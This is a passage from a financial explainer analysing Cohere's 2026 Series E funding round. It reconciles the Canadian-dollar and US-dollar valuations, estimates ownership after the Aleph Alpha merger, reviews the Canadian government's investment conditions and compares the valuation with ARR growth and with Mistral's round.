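Cohere declined to say how much investors had already committed toward the target. Its finance chief, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it", which could be anywhere from just over $2.5 billion to nearly $5 billion. Canada and Schwarz account for up to $1.74 billion of that, so the other investors must have committed at least $760 million together.

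In September, The Globe and Mail reported that Cohere was in talks to raise $2 billion to $3 billion from the Canadian government and existing backers at a $20 billion valuation (cited in Rieger, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*). The October target is two thirds higher than the top of that range. Cohere may have found more demand than it expected, or the newspaper's sources may have described only the first close. If "most of it" means a little over half, the amount secured in October falls within the September range.

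*Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026), a report from the news agency dpa in the Pforzheimer-Zeitung, states in its headline that Schwarz is investing billions but gives no amount for Schwarz. The only known figure is the €500 million from April. The report also describes the round as completed, although only the first part had closed.

### Reconciling the two valuations

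Cohere gave its valuation as C$35.7 billion, including the money raised in the funding round, while Bloomberg reported US$20.5 billion before that money was added.

Press reports that give amounts in both currencies imply an exchange rate of about C$1.40 to the US dollar. *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence* (Chang, 2026) converts C$1.6 billion to about $1.14 billion, and Bloomberg puts the C$7 billion round at up to $5 billion. This rate comes from press conversions, not from an official central bank rate.

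The calculation is then:

- C$35.7 billion minus the C$7 billion of new money is C$28.7 billion.
- C$28.7 billion divided by 1.40 is $20.5 billion.

So Cohere's C$35.7 billion figure is the post-money valuation, and Bloomberg reported the pre-money one. If Cohere's figure had been pre-money, Bloomberg's would have been about $25.5 billion.

Cohere's post-money figure also assumes that it raises the full C$7 billion, which is why Sacra's company profile, *Cohere*, calls the valuation "prospective". If the round stopped at C$4 billion, the post-money valuation would be C$32.7 billion, even though investors would have paid the same price per share. The pre-money figure of $20.5 billion is therefore better to compare with the April reports.

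### Does the $20.5 billion include Aleph Alpha?

Cohere gave a valuation of C$35.7 billion and Bloomberg reported $20.5 billion, but neither published an explanation of whether its figure includes Aleph Alpha. That depends on how many shares Cohere and its investors counted when they set the price.

Suppose Cohere has 90 million shares and has agreed to issue 10 million more to Aleph Alpha's owners at closing. At a valuation of $20.5 billion, each share costs $205 if investors count all 100 million shares, or about $228 if they count only the 90 million that already exist. Investors therefore get about 10% fewer shares for the same money if they leave out Aleph Alpha's shares.

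Several facts suggest that the $20.5 billion figure includes Aleph Alpha. In April, SiliconANGLE described Schwarz's plan as leading a round "into the combined company", and Soltys described the Series E the same way in September. The figure is also almost identical to the $20 billion reported in April for the two companies together. The merger agreement was binding by late October, and investors normally want to count shares that a company has already promised to someone else.

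On the other hand, Cohere did not yet own Aleph Alpha. Rieger said that day that the acquisition was in its "final steps". Bloomberg wrote that the round roughly tripled Cohere's value from a year earlier, comparing the new figure with investors' $7 billion valuation of Cohere alone. This is weak evidence, because a journalist could easily make that comparison without considering Aleph Alpha.

The valuation probably includes Aleph Alpha. If it does, the new investors took some risk, because they paid for a business that Cohere could still fail to acquire. They may have negotiated extra shares in case the merger fell through, but no such clause is public.

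### Who would own the combined company

The table shows the ownership after both the merger and a full round, at the round's price.

| | $20.5 billion includes Aleph Alpha | $20.5 billion is for Cohere alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's earlier shareholders | $18.5 billion (72%) | $20.5 billion (74%) |
| Aleph Alpha's owners | $2.0 billion (8%) | $2.3 billion (8%) |
| New money | $5.0 billion (20%) | $5.0 billion (18%) |
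| Total | $25.5 billion | $27.8 billion |

If the $20.5 billion valuation includes Aleph Alpha, Cohere's earlier shareholders get 90% of that amount and Aleph Alpha's owners get 10%, before the new money dilutes both groups by about a fifth. If it does not, Aleph Alpha's owners receive additional shares worth about $2.3 billion, one ninth of $20.5 billion, and issuing them dilutes the new investors as well.

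These results depend on several assumptions:

- Cohere raises the full C$7 billion.
- All of the money buys new ordinary shares at the same price.
- The reported 90/10 split is correct and applies before the new money arrives.
- Cohere issues no other shares, for example to staff.

The second assumption is the weakest. BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation* described Cohere's August 2025 round as "all-equity, all-primary", meaning that all the money bought new shares from the company. But Schwarz's part of the Series E began as structured financing, which may include a loan or research funding. If Schwarz's $600 million bought no shares, only $4.4 billion of the round would dilute existing shareholders. The new investors would then own about 18% instead of 20%, assuming the valuation includes Aleph Alpha.

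The size of the round affects ownership more. If Cohere raised only $2.5 billion, new investors would own 11%, Cohere's earlier shareholders 80% and Aleph Alpha's owners 9%.

The timing of the 90/10 split also matters. Merger agreements often fix the number of shares that the target's owners will receive, so shares issued later dilute everyone. Aleph Alpha's owners would do much better if the contract instead entitles them to 10% of the company after the Series E. They would then need to receive about $2.8 billion of shares at the round's price, assuming the $20.5 billion valuation is for Cohere alone.

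Rieger reported that Cohere also bought the Czech cybersecurity start-up Aisle in October. If Cohere paid for Aisle partly in shares, as it is doing for Aleph Alpha, each existing shareholder's percentage stake would fall a little further.

Existing shareholders' stakes can rise in value despite the dilution. A 1% stake in Cohere was worth $70 million in September 2025. After the merger and a full round, the same shares would be about 0.72% of the combined company and worth about $185 million. This ignores any shares Cohere issued to staff in between.

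The same method gives rough stakes for the owners whose holdings or investments are known, if the valuation includes Aleph Alpha:

- The Canadian government would own about 4.5% in return for its full $1.14 billion.
- Schwarz would own about 4%. Its $600 million would buy 2.4% if all of it went into shares, and its stake of about 20% in Aleph Alpha would become another 1.6%.
- Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's founder, would own about 2.3%, worth some $570 million, if he still holds the 28% of Aleph Alpha he had in January.

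The Canadian state already had a small indirect interest. The federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada and Nexxus Capital Management together committed $100 million to Cohere in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). Even if the bank had provided all of that, its stake would now be only about 1%.

The value of the shares also depends on their rights. Investors in a private funding round usually receive preferred shares, which often carry the right to be repaid before ordinary shareholders. Preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones, so the percentages in the table would still hold. But a valuation that multiplies the price of a preferred share by the total number of shares wrongly treats ordinary shares as equally valuable.

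If the new investors have a right to be paid first, Aleph Alpha's owners could receive much less in a later sale. For example, if the combined company sold for only $6 billion, the new investors could take $5 billion first, leaving $1 billion for everyone else. Aleph Alpha's owners would then get about $100 million, compared with about $480 million without that right. Both figures assume that they hold ordinary shares and that no earlier investor has priority over them. The kind of share they will receive is not public.

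### Canada's investment and its conditions

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the Canadian investment at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, on the first day of a summit between Canada and the EU. The government is buying shares, so it will gain or lose with other shareholders. The earlier C$240 million, which the Government of Canada (2025) finalised in March 2025, went towards a single C$725 million computing project.

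In Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the government lists what Cohere will do in return:

- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- remain incorporated in Canada, with a headquarters there
- fund joint research with Canadian partners and offer openings to students and people who have just graduated
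- continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The jobs promise is large for a company that expected to have just over 1,000 employees after the merger. MobileSyrup's *Cohere pledges to invest $4 billion into R&D, create 1,500 jobs* (2026) gives higher figures in its headline than the government does. These don't necessarily conflict, because the government's figures are minimums and Cohere may have promised more publicly than it agreed with the government.

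The computing commitment is slightly larger than the government's whole investment and about a quarter of the C$7 billion target. Cohere has to spend heavily on computing anyway to train its AI models, so the commitment mainly determines where it spends some of that money. The extra cost is therefore much less than C$1.7 billion.

Canada will pay in stages, and Cohere will report regularly on its progress towards the commitments. The government has not published the size of the payments or what happens if Cohere falls behind. If it can withhold a later payment when Cohere misses a target, it has leverage until it has paid the full amount. After that, a stake of about 4.5% would not be enough to block decisions by itself, so the government's influence would depend on any special rights in the investment contract.

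These terms allow dual headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, because Cohere's promise to keep a Canadian headquarters doesn't require it to be the only one. On the day of the announcement, dpa described Berlin as a second head office alongside Toronto without suggesting any conflict.

The promise on incorporation is stricter and easier to check than the one on headquarters. Cohere could call almost any office a headquarters, but replacing the Canadian parent company with a German or American one would break the commitment. Under the commitment, the parent stays subject to Canadian law, while Germany has so far received a second headquarters and a promise of special rights.

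The computing commitments can also be compatible, since Cohere could train its models in Canada and run them for European customers on Schwarz's cloud service, STACKIT. Christian Müller, co-chief executive of Schwarz Digits, told dpa that digital sovereignty meant keeping the keys to one's own data, and the group wants to build Cohere's models directly into STACKIT. Both points concern where customers use the models more than where Cohere develops them.

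Conflicts over jobs are more likely. Cohere has promised Canada at least 1,000 new technical jobs and has promised Germany that it will secure jobs and research there. If the company ran short of money, managers would have a reason to make cuts in the country where the penalty was smaller. Canada could have an advantage in such a dispute while it still has payments to withhold. Germany's planned one-euro stake gives it no later payments to withhold, so it would have to rely on the special rights for protection.

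### Does the round support the April valuation?

The April figure of $20 billion came from unattributed press reports about an exchange of shares. In October, several investors agreed to invest at a pre-money valuation of $20.5 billion, which is much better evidence of Cohere's value.

But few of the investors were independent. Schwarz is a part-owner of Aleph Alpha and a supplier to the combined company, so it had reasons to invest besides the return on its shares. Bell is a customer. Nvidia sells the kind of chips Cohere needs for its computing plans. Inovia and Prosperity7 already owned shares, and a high price in the round raises the reported value of those shares. Bullhound Capital is the only named investor without a known previous connection, and the size of its investment is not public.

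The Canadian government also had political reasons to invest. Carney said it was investing on a "commercial basis" alongside private investors, but he called it an investment in "choice" and "security", which a private fund would not normally pay for. If the private investors paid the same price in cash, the government's motives matter less, though its money still made it easier for Cohere to fill the round without lowering the price.

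Canada and Schwarz would provide up to 35% of a full $5 billion round. If the first close was only a little over $2.5 billion, they could have provided almost 70% of it. The undisclosed amount matters because the price would look much more like a commercial one in the first case.

The October price may also have depended on the April one. Schwarz promised its money in April and may have agreed then on a valuation that later investors accepted. Publicity about $20 billion would have made it awkward for Cohere to ask for less. The close match between the two figures could therefore mean that investors confirmed the April value, or only that they used it as their starting point.

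#### Revenue growth

Cohere's growth is a stronger argument for the price. Dina reported that, according to the company, ARR rose by more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026. Investors had valued Cohere at $7 billion at the start of that year. At the same multiple of ARR, its value would have risen to about $18.6 billion.

Revenue growth alone would explain a valuation of almost exactly $18.5 billion, which is Cohere's part of the total if the $20.5 billion includes Aleph Alpha. If the $20.5 billion is for Cohere alone, investors paid about 10% more than revenue growth would explain. Either way, there is little sign that politics or the merger raised the revenue multiple. But the multiple was already very high in 2025, and this comparison can't show whether investors were right to pay it then.

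Cohere did not give its ARR in dollars. If its ARR grew at a steady rate from $62 million at the end of 2024 to the usual estimate of $240 million at the end of 2025, it was about $170 million in September 2025 and $450 million in September 2026. The $20.5 billion valuation would be about 45 times the September 2026 figure.

By these estimates, Cohere's ARR was roughly $320 million at the end of April, which would justify a value of about $13 billion at the 2025 multiple. The April reports implied $18 billion for Cohere. By October, its revenue seems to have grown enough to support that value.

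Growth has nevertheless slowed, from 287% in 2025, by Sacra's estimate, to 165% in the year to September. The company also reported a 20-fold increase in customers, to 300, which would mean it had only 15 a year earlier. ARR less than tripled over the same period, so the average customer now brings in about 87% less. Many of the new customers are probably small or still testing the products, and they could bring in much more revenue if they expand their use. Cohere may also have changed how it counts customers.

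#### The comparison with Mistral

Mistral's September round of €3 billion, at a post-money valuation of €21 billion, offers another check on the price.

To compare the two companies, Cohere's figures have to be in euros, and the press conversions differ. Pforzheimer-Zeitung gives €23.9 billion for C$35.7 billion. Le Monde Informatique's *Cohere lève jusqu'à 7 Md$ canadien pour accélérer dans l'IA souveraine* converts the C$7 billion round to €4.8 billion in its summary but €4.49 billion in the article, where it uses the European Central Bank's reference rate for 29 October. The central bank's rate is the better choice, and at that rate the valuations are:

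| | Mistral | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Value before new money | €18 billion | €18.4 billion |
| New money | €3 billion | Up to €4.5 billion |
| Value after new money | €21 billion | Up to €22.9 billion |
| Part of the company sold | 14% | Up to 20% |

Cohere looks 9% more valuable than Mistral including the new money, but only 2% more valuable without it. Most of the 9% gap comes from Cohere's larger fundraising target. If Cohere's valuation without the new money includes Aleph Alpha, investors valued Cohere alone at about €16.6 billion, slightly less than Mistral.

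This comparison makes Cohere's price look normal for its market, but it does not prove that the price is right, since political enthusiasm for local AI suppliers could have raised both valuations. The two rounds were less than two months apart, so Cohere's investors may also have used Mistral's price as a guide. A fuller comparison would need both companies' revenue and the rights attached to their shares.

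The round is much weaker evidence of Aleph Alpha's value. No investor bought shares in Aleph Alpha separately, and the $2 billion or $2.3 billion assigned to its owners comes from applying the reported 90/10 split to Cohere's price. If the split were actually 95/5 and the $20.5 billion covered both companies, investors would have paid the same price, but Aleph Alpha's owners would receive only about $1 billion.
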